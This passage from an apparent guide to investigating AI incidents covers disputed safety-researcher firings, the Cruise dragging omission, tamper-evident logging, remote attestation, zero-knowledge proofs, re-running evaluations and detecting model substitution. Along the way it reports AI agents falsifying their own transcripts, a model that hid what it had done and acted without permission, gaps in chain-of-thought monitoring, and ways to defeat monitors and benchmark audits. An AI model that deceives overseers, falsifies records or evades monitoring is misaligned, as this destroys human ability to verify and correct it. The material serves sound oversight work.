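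OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not publish specifics.

The researchers say they were doing their jobs. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that policies for the investigation "were being developed in real time" and that Korbak had tried to follow them. They also wrote that Balesni was working with other companies to keep models' reasoning readable, with the knowledge of board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive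 details before sharing material. Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it, and when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to the press.

A letter that twenty House Democrats sent to Altman on 29 October added a detail about the researchers' personal phones. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes reports that OpenAI had checked the phones and found disappearing messages switched on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research and was one of the three outside investigators. If those chats concerned the investigation, losing them would matter to both sides, because the messages could have shown whether anyone shared confidential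 information.

The public evidence cannot settle who is right. The written policies, the dates staff received them, managers' approvals and OpenAI's investigation file would help a great deal. If Korbak's managers approved the same kind of contact with METR in August, OpenAI would struggle to call it a clear violation. If they told him in writing to use a particular channel and he used another, the company's account would be stronger, although a dismissal can result from both a breach of policy and a wish to silence someone.

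SB 53 may not help the researchers much. METR and Redwood are not on its list of protected recipients, so a claim would be easier if the researchers had also raised a qualifying danger inside OpenAI. They would then have to show that doing so contributed to the dismissals.

Korbak and colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR. OpenAI did not do so, and METR is one of the four embedded assessors. The effect of the firings on employees is harder to observe. An investigator interviewing OpenAI's staff now has to consider that some of them may be saying less than they would have in August.

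### Checking what an insider says

According to Constantin, the House Democrats also alleged in their letter that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly answered that tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. The lawmakers were relying on *The New York Times*, so their letter is not a firsthand account.

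OpenAI's report supports part of the two employees' account, because the company admits that its chain-of-thought monitoring did not cover the runs in question. The report doesn't show that anyone warned the executives. An investigator would interview the employees separately and ask each what they saw firsthand, who else was present, and where they had written it down. Messages and meeting invitations could then confirm the date of any warning. An employee's account is more convincing if it leads to a record the investigator did not already know about. Once that record exists, it matters less whether the employee has a grudge or stands to gain financially.

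The lawmakers asked OpenAI to answer by 13 November. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, but a letter from individual members is only a request.

### How Cruise left out part of a collision

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, shows what can happen when investigators rely on a company to present its own evidence. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

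Cruise met regulators the next day. By then, more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging. Staff planned to let officials see the dragging for themselves on video, but connection problems interrupted the video in some of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise described what happened. The company also left the dragging out of its written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car-safety regulator.

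California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen footage only up to the first stop. It learned about the rest from another government agency, asked Cruise for the complete video, and received it on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the department the full video at the first meeting. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits to operate driverless cars in the state.

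Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 people and blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It did not find that employees had set out to deceive them. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. A court might therefore give limited weight to a company-commissioned finding about intent, even one based on extensive interviews.

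Cruise agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000, a civil penalty of $1.5 million to the federal car-safety regulator, and $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission. These sums were small for a company of its size, and the suspension did more damage. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors ended its funding of the robotaxi business in December 2024.

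The regulators could have found the omission sooner by taking a copy of the full video and requiring a written account of everything the car did until it finally stopped. Someone investigating an AI incident can ask for the same things. If Larch shows a recording of the hospital break-in, the investigator should ask for the original file, check when it starts and ends, and compare it with what Larch gave the hospital and the insurer.

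### Letting outsiders in securely

Developers can reasonably object to some requests, because a copy of a model's weights is worth stealing and logs can contain customers' private conversations. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, lists seven risks of outside access, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after the work ends. The paper, which Google supported, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It covers private evaluators rather than regulators, but its principles also suit an incident investigation: people should get only the access their task requires, for a limited time, and there should be a plan in case someone breaks in.

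Hurel and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where an evaluator sends queries to a model and sees only the outputs, from grey-box access to some internal components and white-box access to the weights, architecture and training data. Most questions about a safeguard don't require white-box access:

- **Was the monitor on?** The examiner needs a read-only copy of the logs and configuration history. The company can replace customers' names with codes that stay the same throughout.
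- **Would the filter have blocked the request?** The company runs the old filter on its own computers while the examiner chooses the inputs and watches. Both keep the outputs.
- **How did the model behave?** The examiner queries the exact checkpoint through an API, so the weights never leave the company.
- **What did the code do?** The examiner reads it on an offline computer in a locked room. In litigation, a court's protective order can limit access to named lawyers and experts and restrict what they copy.

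If the two sides don't trust each other, a neutral expert appointed by a court or under a contract can examine the sensitive material and answer agreed questions. This protects secrets well, but the side without access has to rely on the expert's reading of the evidence. The expert's report should at least identify the files and settings used, so that another expert can repeat the work.

The company should not have sole control of the examiner's workspace. In *The New York Times*'s case, OpenAI let the publishers search its training data on virtual machines (isolated computers created in software). In November 2024, after more than 150 hours of searching, the publishers reported that OpenAI engineers had erased the search team's programs and results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but it was of little use without the original folder structure and file names. The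 publishers said they had no reason to believe the deletion was intentional. OpenAI disputed their account and blamed a configuration change that the publishers had requested. A daily encrypted copy of the examiners' notes and results, held by the court or a neutral company, would have preserved most of that work without giving anyone else access to OpenAI's data.

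## Proving that records are genuine

An examiner who obtains a log still needs to know whether anyone changed it after the incident. Larch's monitor log, for example, stops at nine on Saturday evening and resumes on Sunday morning. An employee could hide the gap by adding a few hundred false lines to make it look as if the monitor had run all night. Cryptography can expose this kind of edit, but only if Larch started using it before the break-in.

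### Hashes, chains and timestamps

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 32-byte fingerprint. Nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

Suppose Larch emails its log's hash to the hospital on Sunday and hands over the log a year later. The hospital can hash the log and compare the two hashes. If they match, the file hasn't changed since that Sunday, though its entries may have been false to begin with. If they differ, the hospital can't tell from the hashes what changed or why, and even converting the file to another format would make them differ.

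A log keeps growing, so a single hash soon goes out of date. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. To hide the edit, they have to rewrite every entry from 501 to the end. A computer can do this in seconds, so the chain reveals the edit only if someone the editor doesn't control holds a copy of a later hash.

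*NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing the records of AI agents, traces hash chains to the cryptographers Haber and Stornetta. It credits Schneier and Kelsey with a refinement for machines that an intruder might take over. The machine replaces its secret key after each entry and deletes the old one, so someone who seizes the machine on Saturday can forge new entries but can't alter Friday's without detection.

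A trusted timestamp adds a date that the company doesn't control. Under the RFC 3161 standard, Larch sends a hash of its log to a time-stamping authority, which adds the time, signs both and returns them. The authority never sees the log. Its signature shows that the log existed in that form by that time, but not that Larch wrote the entries when the events happened. Larch could invent Saturday's entries on Tuesday and get a valid timestamp for Tuesday.

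Larch could also time-stamp two versions of a document and later produce the more convenient one, so an examiner should ask the time-stamping authority for its own record of what it stamped for Larch that week. Timestamps depend on signature algorithms, and anyone who breaks the algorithm may be able to forge old timestamps. A company with a long-lived archive should therefore stamp it again with a newer algorithm before the old one is broken.

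### Checking one entry in a million

To check one entry in a hash chain, an examiner needs everything from that entry up to a hash they already trust. That may include other customers' sessions. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs.

Take a log with eight entries. Larch hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, which leaves four hashes, then two, then a single one called the root. To prove that entry 4 is in the log, Larch supplies the entry and three hashes:

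1. The examiner hashes entry 4 and combines the result with the hash of entry 3.
2. They combine that with the joint hash of entries 1 and 2.
3. They combine that with the joint hash of entries 5 to 8 and compare the result with the root.

If the two match, entry 4 was in the log when Larch computed the root. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, the proof for a log of one million entries needs about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in all. A list of every entry's hash would be 32 megabytes.

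Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, works this way. *Right to History* (2026), a proposal to log AI agents' actions in a similar structure, notes that the system now protects billions of certificates, so the size of an AI developer's logs should not be an obstacle.

*RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) defines a second kind of proof for these logs, which shows that a longer version of the log still contains all the entries of an earlier version, unchanged and in order. For a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes. The standard also puts one byte in front of entries and a different byte in front of pairs of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

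Larch could use a Merkle tree to show the hospital its own session without revealing anyone else's, but it would need to add a random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, if a neighbouring entry said only "allowed" or "blocked", the hospital could hash both words and see which one matched.

A proof that one entry is in the log does not show whether events are missing from it. To establish that the monitor recorded nothing between nine and midnight, the examiner needs either all of that evening's entries or the log's root and entry count at both times.

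### Why an outsider must hold the root

If Larch keeps the root only on its own servers, it can edit the log, rebuild the tree and replace the root, and every later check will succeed. Larch therefore has to deposit the root with an outside party, such as an auditor, an insurer, a time-stamping authority or a public log, before it has a reason to change anything. In 1995 Surety, a company that Haber and Stornetta founded, began printing a weekly hash in the classified pages of *The New York Times*, where no one could change it unnoticed.

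The less often Larch lodges a root, the longer it has to rewrite the log unnoticed. If it lodges a root and the number of entries every hour, the gap in the log is on record by midnight. The roots and counts from ten, eleven and twelve o'clock are the same as those from just after nine, so if anyone later adds entries for those hours, the log will no longer match the lodged roots and counts.

Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest operator could show inconsistent versions of even a public log to different people, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Users can detect the inconsistency if they compare the roots they received. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, adds a stronger check by having other parties verify each version of the log before signing it. These parties may also keep full copies.

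Designers of logs for AI systems differ on whether to involve outside witnesses. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) anchors its audit trails on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company can easily rewrite. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes signed receipts for an AI system's policy decisions but includes no outside witnesses, so it calls its system "a local evidence mechanism". An examiner told that a company's logs are "tamper-evident" should ask who outside the company holds the hashes.

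### When a genuine log is wrong

Sealing a log protects its entries only after they are written, so it doesn't prevent false entries. A faulty monitor may record "session checked" after its check has crashed, and a model may itself be able to write to the log. If OpenAI had sealed the transcripts that its agents falsified, it would have preserved the false versions.

The best remedy is to collect the record on a separate system. A network gateway can log an agent's traffic on a machine that the agent cannot reach and has no password for. The two systems should also have separate administrator accounts, since in July someone gained administrator-level control of a server that OpenAI's agents were using. The gateway may capture only encrypted traffic, so the tools the agent calls should send their own records to the same machine.

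Append-only storage prevents later deletion. Some cloud services let a customer lock files until a chosen date, and before then not even the customer's own administrators can delete them. The lock doesn't stop a compromised program from adding false entries, and it doesn't reveal omissions. To expose omissions, the monitor can number its entries and write one every minute to record that it is still running, so that missing entries leave a visible gap.

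Comparing the log with a third party's can reveal both false entries and omissions. If the hospital's server recorded forty commands from Larch's model and Larch's log contains thirty-eight, the examiner can investigate the discrepancy. The two records have to be independent, however, because two dashboards that draw on the same faulty sensor will show the same wrong reading.

### What a chip can prove about its software

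A hash of the monitor's code shows what the code was, but not that any computer ran it. Remote attestation addresses this with hardware. It relies on an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how an outsider can check what is inside:

1. The manufacturer builds a unique secret into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from it, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
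2. When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware up to the application.
3. The outsider sends a random number. The chip signs a report that contains this number and all the hashes, which stops anyone from passing off an old report as new.
4. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones. If the source code is public and always builds into an identical file, they can work out the expected hashes themselves.

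The result is evidence of how the system started. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) says only that the remote system "was launched with" the approved software. A signed report from ten o'clock on Saturday could show which version of the monitor Larch started on a particular machine. It would not show that the monitor worked well, or that customers' sessions passed through that machine, since Larch could run an approved monitor there and send its traffic through another server. The report also would not identify a model loaded after startup, unless the software hashes the weights and adds that hash to a signed report.

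The outsider still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, whose lowest-level code is secret, and trust that it isn't colluding with the cloud provider. They also have to trust the enclave's software. Trask and colleagues give the example of a system with remote login left on, which would let an administrator change the code after the chip had signed the report.

Researchers have broken enclaves by measuring side effects such as timing, by actively interfering with them, and by giving the chip false information about where data sits in memory. Physical attacks are a particular concern. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that designers built these systems to resist software attacks, and *AViD Workshop 2026* describes their protection against sophisticated physical attacks as limited. This may matter little to a bank that rents a cloud server, but a developer under investigation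 may own the building where the chips are and has a motive to tamper with them. As a defence, the workshop suggests an enclosure that prevents or at least records tampering.

Remote attestation adds little computing overhead. The survey reports that protected hardware slows an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by less than 7%, and a 70-billion-parameter one hardly at all. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes protection that extends across several connected GPUs, which earlier systems lacked. The largest models are harder to protect because their weights fill several terabytes, and the workshop considers current systems generally impractical for them.

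AI developers are starting to use this hardware with customers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists collaborations between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic to bring it into production. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing "private inference", in which a customer can check the signed report before sending a prompt. Some systems also keep the reports in public logs, so an auditor can find out later what ran on a given day. These services are meant to keep prompts confidential, but the same reports could help investigate a safeguard if the monitor or filter ran inside the enclave.

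Miller also gives a reason for caution. The reseller OpenRouter disconnected three providers after a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to see who would try to use them. One of the three apparently ran all its models in protected hardware.

### Evaluations inside protected hardware

Remote attestation can also link a test result to a model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this when the auditor and the developer don't trust each other. The auditor loads encrypted test questions and code into an enclave, and the developer loads an encrypted model. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, which is then added to a public log. When a customer later uses the model in an enclave, the software runs only weights whose hash matches the audited model's,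 and it signs a statement linking each answer to that model.

This would be useful after an incident. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use it in court to prove that the model driving at a given time was the one an auditor had tested.

The prototype was small and slow. It ran Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to four bits per weight, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. An ordinary processor without an enclave cost $2.61, so using the enclave more than doubled the cost. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the questions in a knowledge test correctly, while the uncompressed one on the GPU scored 58.9%. An examiner should therefore check that the hash belongs to the version customers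 used, because a certified score for a compressed copy does not measure the uncompressed model.

Google's 2026 pilot applied the idea to a commercial model running on a GPU. Google announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) that outside groups had partnered with it to test a Gemini Flash Lite model without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. According to Trask and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on one Nvidia H100 chip, and staff of the evaluation institute AVERI tested it with unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. A 2024 trial had used only GPT-2, a much older model, and five rows of test data.

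The pilot was designed to protect secrets and would be weaker as evidence against Google. AVERI could not inspect all the code that ran the model, a limit that Trask and colleagues say it knew about and accepted. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the report. Someone investigating a Gemini incident would want another company to do the verification. Trask and colleagues say legal agreements and code review are now bigger obstacles to such tests than computing cost.

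### Zero-knowledge proofs of results

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove mathematically, without relying on a trusted chip, that a model with a particular hash produced a particular output. The proof doesn't reveal the model's weights. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues applied the technique to test results. Their software translates the model's calculations into equations and proves that the company knows weights that satisfy all of them. The company publishes a proof for each answer or combines them into one proof of the overall score.

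The difficulty was the amount of computing the proofs needed. One proof for a language model with 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds and needed a 219-gigabyte file, although anyone could check the result in under three seconds. By November 2026 researchers were working with models more than a million times larger. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that it takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as ordinary use. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented a rival system and compared the two. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) took an approach based on spot checks, which needs less computing.

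| System | Model | Time to prove | Main weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds per proof | Too slow for commercial models |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | About 111 tokens a second on one H100 | By default, each proof checks one token |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Proofs gradually reveal the weights |
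| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion parameters | 450 seconds per proof | By default, tolerates errors in almost half the computation |

By default, FlashProve proves one token, which is enough for a multiple-choice test with single-letter answers but not for a long conversation. Sable can prove a whole reply, at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, so proving 1,000 test replies of that length would cost about $64. But Solberg calculates that a secret model's weights would leak after roughly 20,000 proofs, and recommends the current version of Sable for models whose weights are already public.

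Both systems also replace the model with a version that calculates in whole numbers, because ordinary models give slightly different results on different hardware. Sable's version gives the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time on one set of texts. If a developer served customers the ordinary version, a proof about the whole-number version would not show what customers received.

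Song avoids that substitution by recording the model's normal calculations and proving that a random selection of them is correct within rounding error. This could catch a company that routinely substitutes a cheaper model. It is poorly suited to an incident, where the dispute may depend on one command, because the default settings would accept a reply in which the company had changed almost half of the tokens. Lowering the tolerance to a tenth makes the proof require about 6.6 times as much computation.

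For investigations, the most useful idea may be to postpone the proof, which takes the most computation. In the approach South and colleagues call "predict, then prove", the company saves what it needs when the model answers and proves only the answers that someone later challenges. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that sealing a full record of one calculation by Llama-2-7B in a Merkle tree took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a complete zero-knowledge proof. The company can later open selected parts for checking, though this reveals some of the weights. *TOPLOC* stores even smaller fingerprints of a model's internal calculations, but the verifier needs the model to check them.

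None of these methods shows whether the test itself is any good. As South and colleagues write, a verified evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A company could run twenty tests and prove only the best result, or train the model on the questions beforehand. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reduces the second risk by making the company commit to its weights before the auditor picks the test text. The proofs cover only the model's calculations, not the filters and tools around it. The Hugging Face agents' transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, are also far longer than Sable's longest test, which used 16,384 tokens.

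### Records that nobody sealed

Most records in an investigation today will have no outside hash or signed report behind them. The examiner's first step is to copy everything, hash the copies, and note who handled them. In American federal courts, Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence then lets a qualified person certify that a copy matches its source, usually by comparing hashes, without testifying in person. These steps protect the evidence from that day on but don't rule out earlier changes. To detect those, the examiner has to look for traces that someone altering the records would have forgotten or could not reach.

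Version control is a good place to start because Git, the most common system, already works as a hash chain, in which each saved change includes the hash of the one before it. A company can rewrite this history, and an engineer can put any date on a change, but colleagues' laptops may still hold the original hashes, and the service that hosts the code may have recorded when each change arrived. If Larch kept its monitor's settings in Git, it may have unintentionally made later tampering with them detectable.

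The dates on ordinary files are weaker evidence. Copying a file can reset them, and anyone with access can change them deliberately. They are more useful when the examiner compares them with records that software keeps for its own operation, such as a database's list of transactions. A file's contents may also reveal a forgery. For example, a log entry dated March cannot be genuine if it names a software version that the company first built in May.

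Investigators can compare the log Larch hands over in June with Monday's backup of it. If the backup contains the overnight gap and the June log does not, someone filled it in. If both contain the gap, Larch probably didn't create it after the backup was made. The comparison is stronger evidence when another company stored the backup and Larch could not overwrite it.

Cloud providers hold useful administrative and billing records. Amazon's CloudTrail service logs administrative actions, such as starting a server or changing its permissions, and keeps the logs for 90 days by default, so an examiner has to request them quickly. Customers who want a longer record can also turn on hourly signed hashes. If the monitor ran on its own server, a pause in the server's charges would support the theory that somebody shut it down. Unbroken charges would be weaker evidence that the monitor kept running,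 because an engineer could have stopped it and left the server on.

Other witnesses may have kept records without knowing they mattered. The company that sends alerts to on-call staff should have a record of whether it sent one, and the engineer who installed the update may have texted a colleague about it. Clocks on different systems rarely agree exactly. If the hospital recorded the break-in at 11:04 and Larch at 11:02, the examiner should compare the times of other events that appear in both logs. A constant two-minute difference points to a badly set clock, but a difference that affects only the break-in needs an explanation.

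When records agree and nobody could have coordinated them, the agreement is persuasive evidence that they are genuine, and it may be enough to decide a civil case. If Larch always controlled the only surviving log, and no outside record overlaps with it, the examiner can report finding no sign of tampering but cannot vouch for the log.

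## Checking whether promised evaluations were run and reported faithfully

Suppose Larch, the invented developer, promised in its safety framework to test each new model on 500 requests for help with hacking, using the most effective known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training). It also promised to release the model only if it refused at least 95% of the requests. Larch's system card reports 490 refusals, or 98%. Even if the log behind that number is genuine, the examiner has to check that Larch ran the test it promised. This means checking each part of the promise separately, because Larch may have kept only some of them.

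| Part of the commitment | How it can fail | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right checkpoint | Larch tested an early version and kept training it | Hash of the tested weights, compared with the release record |
| Before the decision | The test finished after the release | Start and end times of the test, and the dated approval |
| Promised test set | Someone dropped the hardest requests, or Larch trained the model on them | Version history of the test file, and a search of the training data |
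| Promised effort | Testers used old jailbreaks or gave up early | Prompts, tool settings, number of attempts, staff hours |
| Stated threshold | The team changed the pass mark after seeing the score | The framework in force that day, and any written test plan |
| Full report | Larch ran the test five times and published the best run | Computing records for every run, compared with the system card |
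| Action on the result | Leaders released a model that had failed | Minutes, release approvals and launch settings |

Effort is the hardest of these to judge, because a dangerous-capability test makes a model look safer if the testers do little to draw out its abilities. The examiner can compare the effort put into the safety test with the effort behind the results the company advertises. If Larch gave the model 64 attempts per problem for an advertised coding score but only one per problem for a hacking test, it should have to explain the difference.

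The examiner can check the threshold only if the company stated a number. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five leading developers still sometimes failed to state one.

Companies sometimes act on a bad result. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI dropped a model it had planned to release in October. The model was not always honest with users about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The *Journal*'s report is based at least partly on an interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems. An examiner would also want the evaluation scores and the record of the decision, since a company can have commercial reasons for cancelling a product.

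### Re-running the test

The examiner should start by counting the refusals in the original transcripts. If there are only 470, the published figure was wrong, and the examiner doesn't need to re-run the evaluation to show it.

If the count is right, the examiner loads the preserved checkpoint, checks its hash, restores the original prompts and settings, and runs the test again. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, notes that this may require a near-identical model version and full documentation of the procedure, which are often hard to get. It suggests that when time is short, examiners repeat the tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

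Suppose the re-run gives 470 refusals in 500, or 94%. Models choose their words partly at random, so two honest runs can differ. The standard error measures how much they typically differ by chance:

√(0.98 × 0.02 / 500 + 0.94 × 0.06 / 500) ≈ 0.0123

The gap between the two runs is 0.04, or about 3.2 standard errors. If nothing had changed between the runs, a gap at least this large would appear about once in 800 attempts, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the re-run had given 483 refusals, the gap would have been 1.4 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

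This formula treats the runs as independent samples, but both used the same 500 requests. McNemar's test is more suitable because it counts only the requests whose outcome changed. The model failed to refuse 10 requests the first time and 30 the second, so between 20 and 40 outcomes changed, depending on how many of the original failures recurred. Dividing the difference of 20 by the square root of the number of changed outcomes gives between 3.2 and 4.5 standard errors, so the conclusion is the same or stronger.

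The re-run's 94% refusal rate has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, so the model's usual rate could still meet Larch's 95% threshold. If ten runs averaged 94%, the margin would shrink to less than one point, and the examiner could say with some confidence that the model falls short.

Selective reporting can also produce a gap. If Larch had run the test five times and published the best result, the score would typically have risen by about one point, too little to explain a drop of four. The examiner has to avoid selective reporting too, because someone who re-runs 40 tests should expect about two to differ by more than two standard errors by chance alone.

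### Innocent causes of a different result

Ruling out chance still leaves many explanations that involve no dishonesty. One is a different inference engine, the software that runs a trained model. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models on six engines, keeping the weights, prompts, hardware and sampling settings the same. One model's score on a school mathematics test ranged from 61.9% to 78.5% depending on the engine. Its vulnerability to jailbreaks varied by 8.9 percentage points, more than twice the drop in Larch's refusals.

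Slight differences in rounding can change one word early in a reply, which may then change everything after it. Some engines also have different default settings. The effect is often small. For example, another model's scores on the same mathematics test varied by less than 0.1 points. Pape and colleagues tested models of up to 30 billion parameters, so their numbers may not apply to the largest models. They also surveyed 35,000 research publications and found that researchers rarely report which engine they used, so the examiner will probably have to ask.

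The examiner can test the other common explanations one at a time:

- Prompts: Someone may have edited the requests or the system prompt. The examiner compares the hashes of the old and new files and runs the old text.
- Tools: A search tool may return different pages a year later. If Larch saved the original results, the examiner can feed those to the model instead.
- Graders: Another AI model often decides what counts as a refusal, and Larch may have updated it. The examiner has both versions grade both sets of transcripts. If the old grader finds 488 refusals in the new transcripts, the change of grader explains nearly all of the gap. People who don't know which run an answer came from can then judge the disputed answers.
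- Sampling settings: A higher temperature makes a model's word choices more random, and a shorter limit on replies can cut off a refusal. The examiner restores the values from the original log.

If restoring one setting brings the score back to about 98%, the examiner has probably found the cause. If nothing does, the more likely explanations are a different checkpoint, undisclosed runs or an altered result. The examiner should then question the person who ran the original test, who may remember a change that nobody recorded.

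### Whether the tested model was the deployed model

A company can run an evaluation properly and then serve customers a different system. An examiner with internal access compares the hash of the weights in the evaluation log with the hash in the serving records, or uses cryptographic proof where the company has it. The system prompt, filters and degree of compression also have to match, since any of these can change how the same model behaves.

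The dispute over whether Google's evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered its Deep Think update depends on such records. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, and that users therefore had a model Google had not announced. The timing suggests this but doesn't prove it.

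Outsiders usually see only the text that a service returns, but researchers have found ways to detect from that text when one model has been substituted for another. One method, fingerprinting, involves sending chosen questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used it to test eight models from each of three unofficial resellers that claimed to offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. Eleven of the 24 services did not match the model advertised, and another three matched it only loosely.

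When Zhang and colleagues tried the method on services whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest ones and missed 5% of substitutions. Some of the eleven mismatches may therefore be errors. In one mismatch, the fingerprint of a supposed GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5, a more expensive model that a reseller would have little reason to supply instead.

A reseller's model can match the expected fingerprint and still perform much worse than the developer's. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched, but they answered about 37% of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. After an incident involving a reseller, the examiner should find out what the reseller was serving before relying on the developer's evaluations.

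It is harder to catch a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, measure how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it. A word to which the model gave probability p has a surprisal of −log p. They add up the surprisal over the whole reply and calculate:

z = (actual surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

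A reply with a z-score above 3 is very unusual for the model. Honest providers use different settings, which can make all their replies look somewhat unusual, so Mei and colleagues first adjust the temperature in their calculation until the z-scores center on zero. They then count the replies that still score above 3 and flag the service if there are more than an honest provider's settings would normally produce.

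In 13 of 16 test settings, 200 requests costing less than 16 cents gave the method at least a 69% chance of catching a provider that replaced 10% of replies. For each of 26 ordinary honest services, it wrongly flagged at most 6.9% of audits. It was weakest when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. It caught that substitution only 33% of the time with short replies from one provider, and at most 7% of the time in one setting with longer replies, even with 400 requests. This weakness matters in an investigation because a developer that quietly changed models would probably use a close relative.

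The method also flagged one provider in at least 79% of audits because the provider added its own system prompt, although it apparently served the right model. The method requires the claimed model's weights, which only the developer has if the model is secret. But it scores ordinary text, so an examiner with access to the weights could try it on replies that customers had saved from the day of the incident.

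For continuous monitoring, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts where two possible first words are almost exactly tied for most likely. At the lowest temperature, the model sometimes gives one word and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that one word stops appearing. They recorded 50 answers to each of up to five such prompts, then collected three new answers to each every day.

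Monitoring 53 services for 23 days revealed lasting changes in 8 of them. One change matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. Checking a service every hour would cost about 52 cents a year. This method doesn't require access to the model's weights, but someone has to record the service's first answers before the incident, and about a fifth of the services in a larger survey had no usable prompts.

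A detected change also doesn't show what changed, or whether anyone intended it. Chauvin and colleagues cite bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's replies for weeks and affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak. A dishonest provider could try to defeat the tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how such a provider might recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the advertised model.

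### Late, shortened and missing reports

Public disputes about evaluations have mostly been about the reports, because outsiders can see when a company publishes a report but not when it runs a test. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its name for a system card. At a summit in Seoul the year before, Google had promised to assess its models' risks before deployment, report on them publicly, and say whether outsiders such as governments took part in the assessments.

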